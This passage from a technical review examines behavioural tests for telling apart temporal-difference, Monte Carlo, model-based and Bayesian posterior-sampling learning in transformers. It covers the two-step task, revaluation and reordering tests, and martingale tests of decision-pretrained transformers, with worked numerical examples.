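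The Bayesian account makes a separate prediction about exploration. An option that has produced a reward in two of three pulls and one that has done so in 29 of 48 both have a posterior mean of 0.6 under a uniform prior, but the player is much less certain about the first. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, takes that difference into account, unlike a rule that compares only the means. Exploration is only indirect evidence, however, because other rules also favour uncertain options, and a transformer that matches Thompson sampling in regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best option) may be using one of them.

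Much of the evidence on in-context learning from rewards comes from bandit tasks, including the classification tasks that Monea, Bosselut and colleagues gave to language models. No pattern of choices in such a task can be evidence for TD over Monte Carlo.

### Deterministic tasks with ample data

When each action always has the same result, observing each transition once is enough to build an exact model, and batch TD reaches the same values through repeated sweeps over the data. Returns also have no noise once the policy is fixed, so a Monte Carlo method gets the exact value from a single return. The Bayesian method's posterior concentrates on the true game. The four methods can make the same choice even if their values differ, as long as they rank the actions in the same order.

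Suppose B had paid 1 in all eight episodes. Monte Carlo, batch TD and certainty equivalence would all value A at 1. The Bayesian with uniform priors would value B at 0.9 and A at 0.6, since A has led to B only once. All four would enter A instead of taking the sure 0.5.

The fruit game shows that agreement between algorithms depends on more than the amount of data. Suppose a long log of random play contains the game's four endings equally often. A planner calculates that left followed by right yields a reward of 9, so it goes left at the start. Q-learning, run repeatedly over the log, also goes left. A Monte Carlo player that averages all the returns after each first action gets the values of the random policy, which favour right. It will switch to left only after it has improved its final choices and kept trying left occasionally, so that better returns outweigh the old ones in the average.

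One-pass TD can also lag behind. In the version where B always gives a reward of 1, a TD learner with α = 0.1 that starts with the A episode ends with V(A) = 0. It then needs eleven more episodes from A before V(A) passes 0.5.

In a small deterministic task, many algorithms would produce rising learning curves and reach the same score in the long run. Most of the evidence that distinguishes them comes from early choices, random outcomes, or changes to the task after learning.

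### One-pass TD and the order of episodes

The original eight episodes can mislead a test for bootstrapping. Because the A episode comes first, one-pass TD leaves V(A) at 0, as Monte Carlo does. An observer who saw the TD player avoid A might conclude that it averages returns, although it bootstraps at every step. Moving the A episode to the end makes different learners produce different results.

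| Learner, starting from 0 | V(A) with the A episode first | V(A) with the A episode last |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass TD, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| One-pass TD, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Monte Carlo | 0 | 0 |
| Batch TD or certainty equivalence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Changing the order therefore reveals one-pass TD only if the sure payment is set so that the player's choice depends on the order. With a payment of 0.5, both one-pass players in the table would stay out of A in either order. A payment of 0.2 would make the choice of the player with α = 0.5 depend on the order. For the other player, the payment would have to be below 0.04.

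A network could use TD without showing an order effect. In the transformer that Wang and colleagues constructed for TD(0), each layer sums the errors from all the stored transitions, so their order does not matter. An order effect would not prove that a network uses TD either, because the network could give more weight to recent tokens for unrelated reasons. It would be stronger evidence for TD if moving the A episode after B's rewards raised V(A) by an amount that depended on the size of those rewards.

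Sutton gives an example in which one-pass TD resembles a learner that considers only immediate rewards. Three states, D, E and F, all have a value of 0.5, and one episode passes through them in that order and ends with a reward of 1. One-step TD raises only the value of F, so an agent facing a choice at D would behave as if the later reward had never happened. Monte Carlo would raise all three values at once. TD would raise the value of E if the agent saw the episode a second time, and the value of D after a third.

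The number of passes through the data also affects which method predicts best. Sutton tested TD(λ) on random walks along a row of states, using 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went through each set repeatedly until its estimates settled, the error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. After a single pass, it was lowest near λ = 0.3. So a network whose errors look most like those of a learner with λ = 0.3 may be using one-step TD with more than one pass instead of mixing long and short targets, and an experimenter would have to include that possibility among the candidates.

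### Fitting algorithms to choices

To work out how probable each algorithm makes the observed choices, researchers need a rule that turns values into probabilities, such as

P(enter A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − 0.5])),

where β sets how strongly the player responds to the difference between the value of A and the sure payment. A larger β makes the choices more consistent, while β = 0 makes them random.

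Suppose a planner that uses certainty equivalence receives the same offer 100 times, always after the original eight episodes, and enters A 78 times. An experimenter fits batch TD and Monte Carlo to these choices, letting β vary. Batch TD, with V(A) = 0.75 and β of about 5.1, predicts a 78 per cent chance of entering. Monte Carlo has V(A) = 0, so no positive β can raise its prediction above 50 per cent. The choices are more than ten million times as probable under batch TD as under Monte Carlo. This is overwhelming evidence that TD is the better of the two, even though the choices came from a planner. If the experimenter also fitted certainty equivalence, it would tie exactly with batch TD.

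Adjusting the free parameter β lets more algorithms make the same prediction. TD(λ) with λ = 0.2 gives A a value of 0.60 and also predicts 78 per cent if β is about 12.7. A Bayesian learner that assigns probability 1 to A leading to B gives A a value of 0.70 and makes the same prediction if β is about 6.3. These candidates would continue to fit equally well however many times the same offer was repeated.

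An experimenter can check in advance whether a task separates the candidate algorithms by running a model recovery test. They simulate each algorithm on the task, fit every candidate to each simulated record, and count how often the algorithm that generated a record also fits it best. The simulations should use realistic parameter values and the same number of choices as the real experiment. If TD fits a planner's records best as often as planning does, the task cannot separate the two, and the experimenter needs a different one.

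For the single offer, we can work out the result without simulation. Of the seven players in the earlier comparison, four value A above 0.5 and three value it below 0.5. Within each group, any player can match another's choices exactly with a suitable β. Varying the sure payment would help, because the payment at which a player is equally likely to enter or stay out equals its V(A). A recovery test with enough different payments would then tell all the players apart except batch TD and certainty equivalence.

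Even a task designed to separate TD from planning, such as the two-step task from neuroscience, needs a recovery test with the candidates under study. For the fruit game, the test would have to add Monte Carlo and a planner to the three candidates that Demircan, Saanum and colleagues compared. It should also use the same mixture of random and self-chosen episodes, since the random episodes could lead a Monte Carlo player to make a different first choice from the other candidates.

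Even when recovery succeeds, a network that follows none of the candidate algorithms will still fit one of them best, so the experimenter should also check whether simulating the best-fitting algorithm reproduces the network's pattern of choices. This check is easier with networks than with animals, because the experimenter can give a network the same eight episodes in any order and read its exact probability of entering A, rather than estimate it from a limited number of noisy choices.

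## Behavioural tests that separate temporal-difference, Monte Carlo and model-based learning

Psychologists and neuroscientists developed most of the relevant tests to study people and animals. The tests usually distinguish a learner that adjusts a stored value after each event and discards the event from a planner that remembers what leads to what. The experimenter changes one part of a task and checks whether the subject's choices in another part change.

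A transformer does not fit this contrast because it does not have to discard anything. It can reread its whole context before every choice, and the context can span many episodes, as Wang and colleagues point out. Rereading lets a TD learner reuse each recorded transition, so batch TD passes tests that one-pass TD fails. These tests therefore detect Monte Carlo and one-pass TD well but do not reliably distinguish batch TD from planning.

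### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave 17 people a task with two choices per trial. The first choice was between two options, which we can call left and right. Left led to one state, say red, on 70 per cent of trials (a common transition) and to another, say blue, on the rest (a rare transition). For right, the percentages were reversed. The participant then chose between two further options in that state, each with its own probability of paying money. These probabilities drifted slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so participants had to keep learning over the 201 trials.

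The most informative trials are those on which a participant picks left, lands in the blue state, which is usually reached by picking right, and receives a payment. A learner that repeats what worked will pick left again. A planner will now value the blue state more highly and switch to right to get there. If the blue state pays nothing, the first learner switches and the planner stays with left. After a common transition, where the choice leads to its usual state, both learners stay if they received a payment and switch if they did not.

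Researchers measure these reactions with the stay probability, the share of trials on which a participant repeats the previous first choice. This probability depends only on the payment under simple reinforcement, whereas under planning the payment and the transition interact, so that a rare transition reverses the effect of the payment.

Daw and colleagues found both effects, so they fitted a hybrid of the two learners:

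Q(left) = w Q_planner(left) + (1 − w) Q_TD(left).

The weight w is 0 for pure TD and 1 for pure planning, and its median across participants was 0.39. Suppose all estimates start at 0.5, both learners move them halfway to each new target, and the TD learner uses the payment as its target. After a payment on a rare transition, the planner prefers right by 0.10 and the TD learner prefers left by 0.25. With w = 0.39, the hybrid prefers left by 0.11 in this case and by 0.19 after a payment on a common transition. The hybrid therefore tends to repeat its choice in both cases, but more strongly after a common transition.

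The TD learner in this model goes through each trial once. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, use an update equivalent to

Q(left) ← Q(left) + α[V(s′) + λ(r − V(s′)) − Q(left)],

where s′ is the state that followed the first choice and r is the payment. With λ = 1, the target is r, so this is Monte Carlo with a fixed learning rate, and the transition makes no difference. With λ = 0, the target is the value that the state had before the payment. The latest payment then affects a first choice only after that choice has led to the same state again. Neither update produces the planner's reversal.

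### Batch TD on the same trials

A TD learner that can reread the log behaves differently. To keep the arithmetic short, we can use a reduced version of the task from Akam and colleagues, in which each coloured state has only one option. Batch TD settles on the values that a planner would compute from the observed frequencies, which for left gives

Q(left) = p̂(red|left)V(red) + p̂(blue|left)V(blue).

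Suppose a log of 20 trials contains ten choices of each option. Each option led to its usual state seven times. Half the trials with each option ended in reward, as did half the trials that reached each state, so all the estimates are 0.5. The player then chooses left once more. The table lists the new values of left and right after each possible result.

| Result of trial 21 | Monte Carlo (left, right) | Monte Carlo prefers | Batch TD (left, right) | Batch TD prefers |
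|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, payment | 0.545, 0.500 | Left | 0.533, 0.514 | Left |
| Rare transition, payment | 0.545, 0.500 | Left | 0.517, 0.532 | Right |
| Common transition, no payment | 0.455, 0.500 | Right | 0.467, 0.486 | Right |
| Rare transition, no payment | 0.455, 0.500 | Right | 0.483, 0.468 | Left |

Batch TD produces the same pattern as the planner in every row. A reward in the blue state raises the target for every recorded move into that state, and most of those moves came from choosing right. Two sweeps through the log are enough if the learner divides each total change by the number of visits, so even a shallow transformer could produce the pattern this way.

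The differences in the table are small because one new trial has little effect on an average of ten. Since payments drift, a sensible learner would give recent ones more weight. The two methods would still agree, because batch TD with a weight on each recorded error converges to weighted averages, and a planner that uses the same weights computes the same values.

Weighting recent trials more heavily makes w harder to interpret. Suppose the latest payment and the latest transition each count for half of their averages. After a payment on a rare transition, the estimated chance that left leads to blue jumps from 0.3 to 0.65, and left and right nearly tie, at 0.66 and 0.675. After a payment on a common transition, left is ahead by 0.14. A single learner therefore shows both an effect of payment and an interaction, and so looks like a mixture of two methods. Akam and colleagues observed the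 same change in a simulated planner that revised its transition estimates quickly. An intermediate w would therefore not prove that a transformer combines TD with planning, and a w near 1 would fit both batch TD and planning.

### Model-free learners that look like planners

Akam and colleagues showed that even a learner that discards past trials and never plans can produce the planner's pattern.

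The usual analysis of the two-step task can make a model-free learner look model-based. It tests whether payment and transition type interact in their effect on whether the learner repeats its choice. In a reduced version of the task, 80 per cent of transitions are common. One state pays with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the two swap every 50 trials. A simulated λ = 1 learner showed a clear interaction in this task, although its update ignores the transition. The interaction arises from the values the learner held before the trial. When it picks the better option, it usually already values that option much more than the other, so it would probably repeat the choice anyway. Of these better choices, 80 per cent end in either payment after a common transition or no payment after a rare one, compared with 20 per cent of the worse choices. These outcomes therefore occur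 more often on trials where the learner already strongly preferred the option it chose.

The interaction disappeared when Akam and colleagues added a regression predictor for whether the previous choice had been the better one. With a transformer, the experimenter can avoid this problem by writing the log and changing only its last trial, as in the table above.

The other cause is harder to eliminate, because a model-free learner may divide the task into different states from those the experimenter intended. For example, it can treat the result of the last trial as a cue and learn separate values for left and right after each of the four results. It then acquires a fixed habit of going left after a reward in red or no reward in blue, and right after a reward in blue or no reward in red. This looks like planning, although the learner never predicts where an action leads. A regression that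 includes several past trials can distinguish this habit from planning, because the habit depends only on the last trial, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier ones.

A more sophisticated learner assumes that either red or blue is currently the good state and updates the probability of each with Bayes' rule. If it starts from even odds, one reward in blue raises the probability that blue is good to 0.8, and a learned rule then picks right. This learner resembled a planner even in the regression with several past trials. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices, but their simulations had 10,000 trials per session, and they warned that real data sets are usually much smaller.

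The objection is particularly relevant to networks trained on the task itself. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found that planning gains no more reward than model-free learning in the original two-step task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, both methods were rewarded on about 56 per cent of trials, so training a network for reward on that version does not favour planning. In the reduced version, the planner was rewarded on 65 per cent of trials and the λ = 1 learner on 59 per cent, but the learner that inferred the good state did about as well as the planner. The recurrent network that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained in 2016 could have learned a rule like that learner's.

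Akam and colleagues suggest several remedies, including less training and the use of neural data. Another is to occasionally reverse which option usually leads to which state, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. A reward in blue then no longer reliably indicates that right is the better option. The better option depends on both which state gives reward and which option leads there, so a fixed rule has to distinguish four situations instead of two, and a network is less able to succeed with a simple rule stored in its weights. Batch TD would still succeed, because the reversed transitions appear in the log and the learner can give them more weight than the old ones.

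### Reward and transition revaluation

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used a revaluation test with three phases. Participants first learned two chains of three states, one ending in a larger reward than the other. They then saw the chains only from the middle state onwards, with one of two changes. In reward revaluation, the two final rewards swapped places. In transition revaluation, the rewards stayed where they were, but each middle state now led to the other chain's final state. Finally, participants said which starting state they preferred. Either change makes the previously worse start the better one.

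According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers traditionally assumed that both versions measure model-based learning, because participants do not return to the starting states after the change. Monte Carlo and one-pass TD have no new experience from those states, so they keep the old preference. A planner adjusts to both changes, while a successor representation learned in one pass adjusts only to new rewards.

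In the first experiment, 58 people adjusted to both changes, but more to the change in rewards. Neither planning nor a successor representation alone predicts this, but a mixture of the two fitted the results well. The pattern could also come from a planner that learns transitions more slowly than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulated such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

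A second experiment by Momennejad and colleagues provides evidence against that explanation. It added a condition in which a large new reward changed the best choice at a middle state without changing the available moves. A planner that is slow only with transitions should handle this change as well as it handles other changes in reward. A successor representation should fail, because it still predicts the visits that followed from the old choice. Participants adjusted less to this change than to ordinary reward revaluation, and about as much as to transition revaluation.

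Batch TD, by contrast, can adjust to both changes. Suppose the final rewards are 10 and 1, and the log contains five passes through each full chain, then ten through each shortened chain after the change.

- In reward revaluation, the final state of the first chain has paid 10 five times and 1 ten times, for an average of 4. The other final state has an average of 7. Batch TD passes these values back to the starting states.
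- In transition revaluation, the first middle state has led to the reward of 10 five times and to the reward of 1 ten times. The starting states again end up at 4 and 7.

A planner that estimates its model from the same log computes the same values, and both methods now rate the second start higher. Rereading the log doesn't change the Monte Carlo estimates, because the only recorded returns from the starting states are still 10 and 1.

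With five passes after the change, both starts would have a value of 5.5, and with fewer, batch TD and the planner would both keep the old preference. An experimenter might mistake this for habit, but can avoid the error by including more passes after the change or telling the model that the old arrangement no longer applies.

A learner that uses the successor representation can also adjust to changes in both rewards and transitions by rereading the recorded moves. If it repeats its update over all of them until its table of predicted visits stops changing, its values equal the planner's. A transformer that adjusted only to new rewards would therefore probably be using visit predictions it had stored earlier, or visits it had counted over complete episodes.

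A transformer could plausibly store results, as Fang and Rajan's navigation model did. If its positions attend only to earlier ones, a result cached before the change cannot reflect it. Revaluation tests could therefore show whether a transformer relies on cached results or recomputes values when it has to choose, but not whether it recomputes them by batch TD or planning.

### Joining fragments of trajectories

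In another test, the log never contains a complete route from a choice to its reward. In the fruit game, for example, some fragments record that left leads to the apple and right to the orange. Other fragments end at a fruit and record a reward of 9 for the apple or 6 for the orange. The model then has to choose between left and right at the start.

Monte Carlo finds no reward after either first choice, so it cannot rank them. Batch TD and a planner both choose left, valuing it at 9 and right at 6 if we ignore discounting. The values from one-pass TD depend on the order of the log. With α = 0.5, it values left at 2.25 and right at 1.5 if the endings come first, but both values stay at 0 if the endings come last. A successor table that starts empty and is updated once per transition depends on the order in the same way.

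*One for All* (2026) reports a result close to this test. A 30-layer transformer received 32 separate transitions from a two-dimensional state space and accurately recovered the value function across that space, apart from a constant offset. *One for All* argues that this requires the transformer to carry out the TD update correctly. The context contained no complete trajectories, so the transformer could not have averaged their returns. But a planner that fits a model to the same transitions could also recover the values, so the result does not establish that the transformer used TD.

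Fang and Rajan's navigation model, with its shortcuts through unrecorded places, must have done more than join fragments.

Longer chains of fragments would make the test more informative. If each layer performs one sweep of one-step TD, with value estimates starting at zero, a reward can travel back only one transition per layer. A five-layer network could not then connect a choice to a reward at the end of an eight-transition chain. A network that combined transitions into two-step jumps, and those into four-step jumps, could cover all eight in three rounds. Success on a chain longer than the number of layers would rule out one sweep of one-step TD per layer. This test is practical for small transformers, but Llama 3 70B would need a chain of more than 80 transitions and would have to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

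### Reordering the same experience

An experimenter can shuffle a log by reordering whole episodes or individual transitions. Reordering episodes changes the estimates of one-pass TD, as the eight textbook episodes showed, but not those of batch TD, a planner or a Monte Carlo learner that weights all returns equally. Reordering transitions also removes the link between a state and the rewards that followed it, so Monte Carlo can no longer compute returns unless it can work out which transitions belonged together. Batch TD and planning still give the same values, because they need only each state, its reward and the next state.

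To see why order does not matter to batch TD, suppose the value is a weighted sum of features, V = wᵀx, where w is now a list of feature weights. Two totals then contain everything that the method needs from the log:

b = Σ xr and H = Σ x(x − γx′)ᵀ.

Each sweep changes the weights by α(b − Hw). Starting from zero, the weights are αb after one sweep and 2αb − α²Hb after two, so the weights after every later sweep are a combination of b, Hb, H²b and so on.

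The Krylov dimension of such a sequence is the number of independent directions in it. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this dimension sets the smallest context size that can exactly reproduce a given number of TD steps, if all the steps share one linear readout. In one experiment, a compressed context accurate to 0.01 was 88.7 per cent smaller than the statistics that TD normally needs.

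A network could therefore discard the order of the transitions and still run batch TD. But when each state has its own estimate, b and H contain only total rewards, visit counts and counts of moves between states, which are the same totals a planner uses to estimate its model.

As with the textbook episodes, a change in choices after a shuffle is good evidence for one-pass TD only if the size of the change depends on the rewards.

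### What each method predicts

The table assumes that all estimates start at zero, that Monte Carlo weights all returns equally, and that the log contains enough experience after any change. It uses the version of the successor representation that processes each transition once.

| Test | One-pass TD | Batch TD | Monte Carlo | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task: switches after a payment on a rare transition | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
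| Adjusts to reward revaluation | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusts to transition revaluation | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Joins fragments | Only if the later fragment comes first | Yes | No | Only if the later fragment comes first | Yes |
| Values change when episodes move | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Values survive shuffled transitions | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The successor representation passes the two-step test because the transition probabilities stay fixed, so its learned table of expected future state visits remains accurate while the rewards change. Russek and colleagues argue more generally that choices can look model-based when TD learns over a successor representation.

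The columns for batch TD and model-based learning are identical because both methods compute the same values from the same recorded transitions. More tests of the same kind would not separate them, so an experimenter has to provide information that does not come as recorded transitions.

For example, the prompt could state in words that left leads to red 70 per cent of the time and right leads to blue 70 per cent of the time, then show a single trial in which left led to blue and was rewarded. Batch TD on that log raises only the value of left, so it chooses left again. A planner that uses the instructions raises the value of right more than that of left, so it switches to right. The difference should be clearest early, before the log has enough trials to estimate the probabilities. Switching would show that the model uses knowledge of the transitions, but it would not rule out bootstrapping,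 because the model could generate imagined transitions from the instructions and apply TD to them, as Dyna does.

### Language models on the two-step task

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 showed signs of model-based learning in the two-step task, but batch TD over the trials in the prompt could produce the same signs. The version of the task that Demircan and colleagues gave to Llama has no rare transitions, so it does not allow the stay-probability test.

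Later work with Centaur tested how well a language model predicts people's choices. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a dataset of more than ten million human decisions from 160 experiments, written out as text. Its developers regard it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition, partly because it predicts choices accurately across many tasks.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that accurate prediction does not show that a model uses human-like mechanisms. They used retrieval to add a description of the two-step task's structure to other language models' prompts. Without specific training on the task, these models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

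This criticism is convincing, but the comparison provides little evidence about which algorithm any of the models uses. Centaur is trained to predict the participant's next choice, whether or not that choice earns a payment. Human choices in this task show effects of both reinforcement and planning, so an accurate predictor has to reproduce both, whatever it computes internally. The other models had information about the task's structure that a planner could use, but a good fit to human choices does not show that they used it to plan.

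Other recent work casts doubt on the hybrid formula even as a description of people. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the constant w with a weight that varies from trial to trial. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model write and revise programs that predict choices in a data set of 548 people. They compared the programs on participants held out from the search, using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. A simple TD model scored 257.9 and a hybrid with planning scored 255.2. The language model's programs averaged about 241 in one version of the search and about 221 in two others.

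Adding a planner improved the fit only slightly, while programs outside the standard set improved it much more. The same could happen with a transformer.

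## Tests of the Bayesian account

Of the four accounts, only the Bayesian one has a mathematical argument that training should produce it. Under certain assumptions, a network that minimises its prediction loss over many tasks behaves like a Bayesian learner, whatever steps it uses internally. Researchers can also check the account's predictions about action probabilities without looking inside the network.

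### From prediction loss to a posterior

Suppose a network trains on many two-option bandits. Option X is good in half of them, where it gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and bad in the other half, where that probability is 0.2. Option Y gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in every bandit. The network's input does not label X as good or bad.

Suppose X has paid once and the network has to predict its next reward. Among training bandits where X pays on its first pull, X is good in 80 per cent, so it pays again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the network gives a payment the probability q, its expected log loss is

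L(q) = −0.68 log q − 0.32 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.68. This is the posterior predictive probability, the forecast of a Bayesian whose prior matches the training tasks. Nothing in the training mentions Bayes' rule.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a general training procedure that repeatedly samples a task, clears the network's memory, and adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss on a sequence from that task. The predictor with the lowest expected loss is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that such a network's memory keeps a running record of sufficient statistics, the totals that contain everything the data reveal about the task. For option X, these are the numbers of pulls and payments.

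A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) learns to predict the best option instead of the next reward. After one payment from X, the correct label is X in 80 per cent of the training bandits, so the loss is lowest when the network gives X a probability of 0.8, which is the posterior probability that X is best. A network that samples its action from this output therefore does posterior sampling without drawing a task from the posterior. Lee and colleagues sampled actions this way when DPT collected its own data. When they gave it a fixed log, they took the most probable action, which is not posterior sampling.

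### What the proof assumes

Lee and colleagues proved that an ideal DPT produces each trajectory with the same probability as a posterior sampler. The proof assumes that the network exactly reproduces the conditional probabilities of its training distribution for every context. With more data and enough capacity, a real network can approach this but not fully reach it.

The training logs also have to be compliant, meaning that whoever collected them chose actions based only on the observed history. If an expert who knew the task had always picked the best option, a single pull of X would show that X is the best, whatever reward it gave. When Lee and colleagues trained a DPT on logs biased towards the best option, it behaved like a pessimistic algorithm that avoids options with little data. This would make sense if the network had learned to treat an option's absence from the log as evidence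 against it.

Tasks with several steps need a change to the training. A posterior sampler draws one task at the start of an episode and acts on it until the end. If a goal is equally likely to be in the east or the west, an agent that redraws at every step may walk back and forth. In the proof, the network therefore also receives the optimal actions for earlier states in the episode as input. Lee and colleagues trained their DPT without this input and describe it as an approximation. Bandits do not need this change because each episode has only one choice.

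Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replaced the assumption of an exact match with a bound on the error. Suppose a network trains on n trajectories of T steps, with no reward above 1 in size. With probability 1 − δ, its expected total reward differs from that of its target algorithm by at most

cT²√R [√(log(NT/δ)/n) + √ε].

Here c is a constant, N measures how many algorithms the network can represent, and ε measures how far the best of them is from the target. R compares the trajectories the target produces with those in the training data. If the data come from uniformly random choices among five options and the target always picks the same one, R grows fivefold with every step and is nearly 10 million after ten. The bound therefore guarantees little over hundreds of steps unless the training data resemble the target's behaviour.

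The algorithm a transformer is trained to match depends on the labels. It is Thompson sampling when the labels are optimal actions, and another algorithm when they come from that algorithm's saved histories. By the same argument, a language model should make Bayesian forecasts of text, but this implies much less about how it will act to earn rewards.

In the bandit experiments of Lee and colleagues, DPT matched Thompson sampling in regret, but it also matched UCB, which picks the option with the highest optimistic reward estimate. Regret alone is therefore not enough to test the Bayesian account.

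### Two conditions a posterior sampler must meet

Chen and colleagues derived two more specific tests from a broad definition. A network with action probabilities π(a|D), given a log D, counts as a posterior sampler if there is some prior over the unknown task θ and some fixed rule K for which

π(a|D) = ∫ K(a|θ) p(θ|D) dθ.

In Thompson sampling, K puts all its probability on the best action for θ. Other rules are possible, as long as the log affects the action only through the posterior.

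**Equal sufficient statistics must give equal action probabilities.** After an option gives rewards of 1, 0 and 1, a posterior sampler for a stable bandit must have the same action probabilities as it would after 0, 1 and 1. If rewards can instead be any number, with normally distributed noise of known variance, rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 from an option must have the same effect as two rewards of 0.5, because the count and the total are the same.

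A network can meet this condition without being Bayesian. UCB, for example, also uses only the number of pulls and the average reward of each option. A learner with a fixed learning rate would not meet the condition.

**Action probabilities must not drift on average.** After one payment, the posterior sampler picks X with probability 0.8. Suppose it pulls X in imagination and draws the reward from its own forecast. With probability 0.68 the imagined pull pays, and the probability that X is good rises to 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.94. Otherwise it falls to 0.5. The average is

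0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80,

which is where it started. Imagined data contain no new information, so they can move the probability in either direction but cannot change it on average. A sequence with this property is a martingale.

### Results for three kinds of network

Chen and colleagues trained small networks, with four layers and vectors of 32 numbers, on logs from three kinds of bandit. The first had normal rewards and the second had rewards of 0 or 1 (Bernoulli), with five options each. The third was the linear bandit, in which ten options share two unknown parameters. The logs contained up to 500 pulls, or 200 in the linear case.

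DPT predicts only actions, so it cannot generate the imagined rewards that the martingale test requires. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the optimal action and its reward, while GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in logs produced by Thompson sampling.

For the first condition, they either sorted the pulls in each of 5,000 logs from lowest to highest reward, or replaced each option's rewards with its average plus random noise, adjusted to keep the total the same. They then compared the average action probabilities before and after the change. All three networks failed in every setting, usually with extremely small p-values.

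For the martingale test, they fixed one starting log in each setting and had the network generate 5,000 continuations. DPT′ failed every time. GDPT failed in all but two cases, both in Bernoulli bandits with a starting log that GDPT had collected itself. The p-values were 0.099 for 100 imagined pulls after 50 real ones and 0.094 for 400 after 100. GDPT's other 13 p-values in that setting were below 0.05, but five of them were above 0.01 and would not be significant after a standard correction for 15 tests.

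The networks still made good decisions. In the normal bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, and DPT′ came close to it when choosing from fixed logs.

Sensitivity to order explains only part of the failure. Lee and colleagues trained their DPT mostly on shuffled logs and without positional encodings, which mark each token's position. Chen and colleagues added learned positional encodings. They then built versions of DPT and DPT′ whose output could not depend on order, and tested them in the normal bandits. Sorting no longer had any effect, but both versions still failed the replacement test, and DPT′ still failed the martingale test.

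### How large the deviations are

A p-value of 10⁻¹¹² shows that a difference is almost certainly real, but does not show that it is large. The test that Chen and colleagues used, a paired Hotelling test, computes

T² = Nd²,

where N is the number of pairs. The quantity d is the average difference divided by the spread of the differences, for whichever combination of actions makes it largest. We can therefore work backwards from the p-value to d.

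| Network and test | p-value | d |
|---|---|---|
| DPT, normal bandit, fixed log of 50, sorted | 3 × 10⁻¹¹² | 0.32 |
| DPT, normal bandit, fixed log of 100, rewards replaced | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | above 0.53 |
| DPT, linear bandit, own log of 25, rewards replaced | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 |
| GDPT, Bernoulli bandit, own log of 300, sorted | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.13 |
| DPT′, normal bandit, fixed log of 50, 400 imagined pulls | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | above 0.53 |
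| GDPT, Bernoulli bandit, own log of 50, 100 imagined pulls | 0.099 | 0.04 |

With 5,000 pairs and five options, the test rejects the null hypothesis whenever the observed d is above about 0.044. The first row would have a p-value of about 0.03 if the same d came from 100 pairs.

Even d does not give the deviation in percentage points. If the changes in an action's probability from sorting have a standard deviation of 5 points, a d of 0.32 means an average shift of at most 1.6 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the average shift could be 6.4 points.

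For the first condition, d can also be a misleading measure of the failure's size. A posterior sampler's probabilities should not change for any log, so any spread in the differences is also a departure from posterior sampling. A network that raised X by exactly 0.1 points every time would have an enormous d, while one that moved X up or down by 30 points at random would pass.

Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities, is a better measure. Chen and colleagues report that in normal bandits with fixed logs, the distance from Thompson sampling stayed above zero for both DPT′ and GDPT. But the option averages in those bandits come from a uniform distribution, whereas Gaussian Thompson sampling uses a normal prior. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in their own baseline. An exact Bayesian learner with the correct prior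 would therefore also differ slightly from the baseline.

The altered logs are also very unusual, so training does little to make a network handle them correctly. Under random choices, the chance that 50 rewards arrive in ascending order is about 1 in 3 × 10⁶⁴. The replacement noise is uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58 before the adjustment, almost twice the real noise's 0.3. An exact posterior sampler given the true noise level would not adjust for this difference, but a network that had inferred the noise level from the log could reasonably do so.

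Chen and colleagues chose alterations that change the distribution of logs because differences could otherwise cancel when averaged. An experimenter could avoid this by shuffling ordinary logs and recording the average absolute change in each action's probability. In the Bernoulli bandits, the experimenter could also compute the exact posterior probability that each option is best and report the network's error in percentage points. With both measurements, the experimenter could tell whether the networks are poor posterior samplers or good approximations with small systematic errors.

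### Imagined rewards that are too good

The martingale test is valid only if the network draws imagined rewards from the same beliefs that determine its actions. The training of DPT′ violates this condition because its reward label is the reward of the optimal action. An ideal DPT′ that picks an action therefore draws a reward as if that action were known to be best.

In the earlier example, DPT′ picks X with probability 0.8. Its imagined pull then pays with probability 0.8, the rate for a good X, instead of the correct 0.68. The average probability that X is good rises to

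0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85.

If it picks Y, the probability stays at 0.80, because Y's rewards carry no information about X. Across both cases, the average rises from 0.80 to about 0.84 after one imagined pull, even though the action probabilities are exactly those of a posterior sampler. More pulls would raise the average further.

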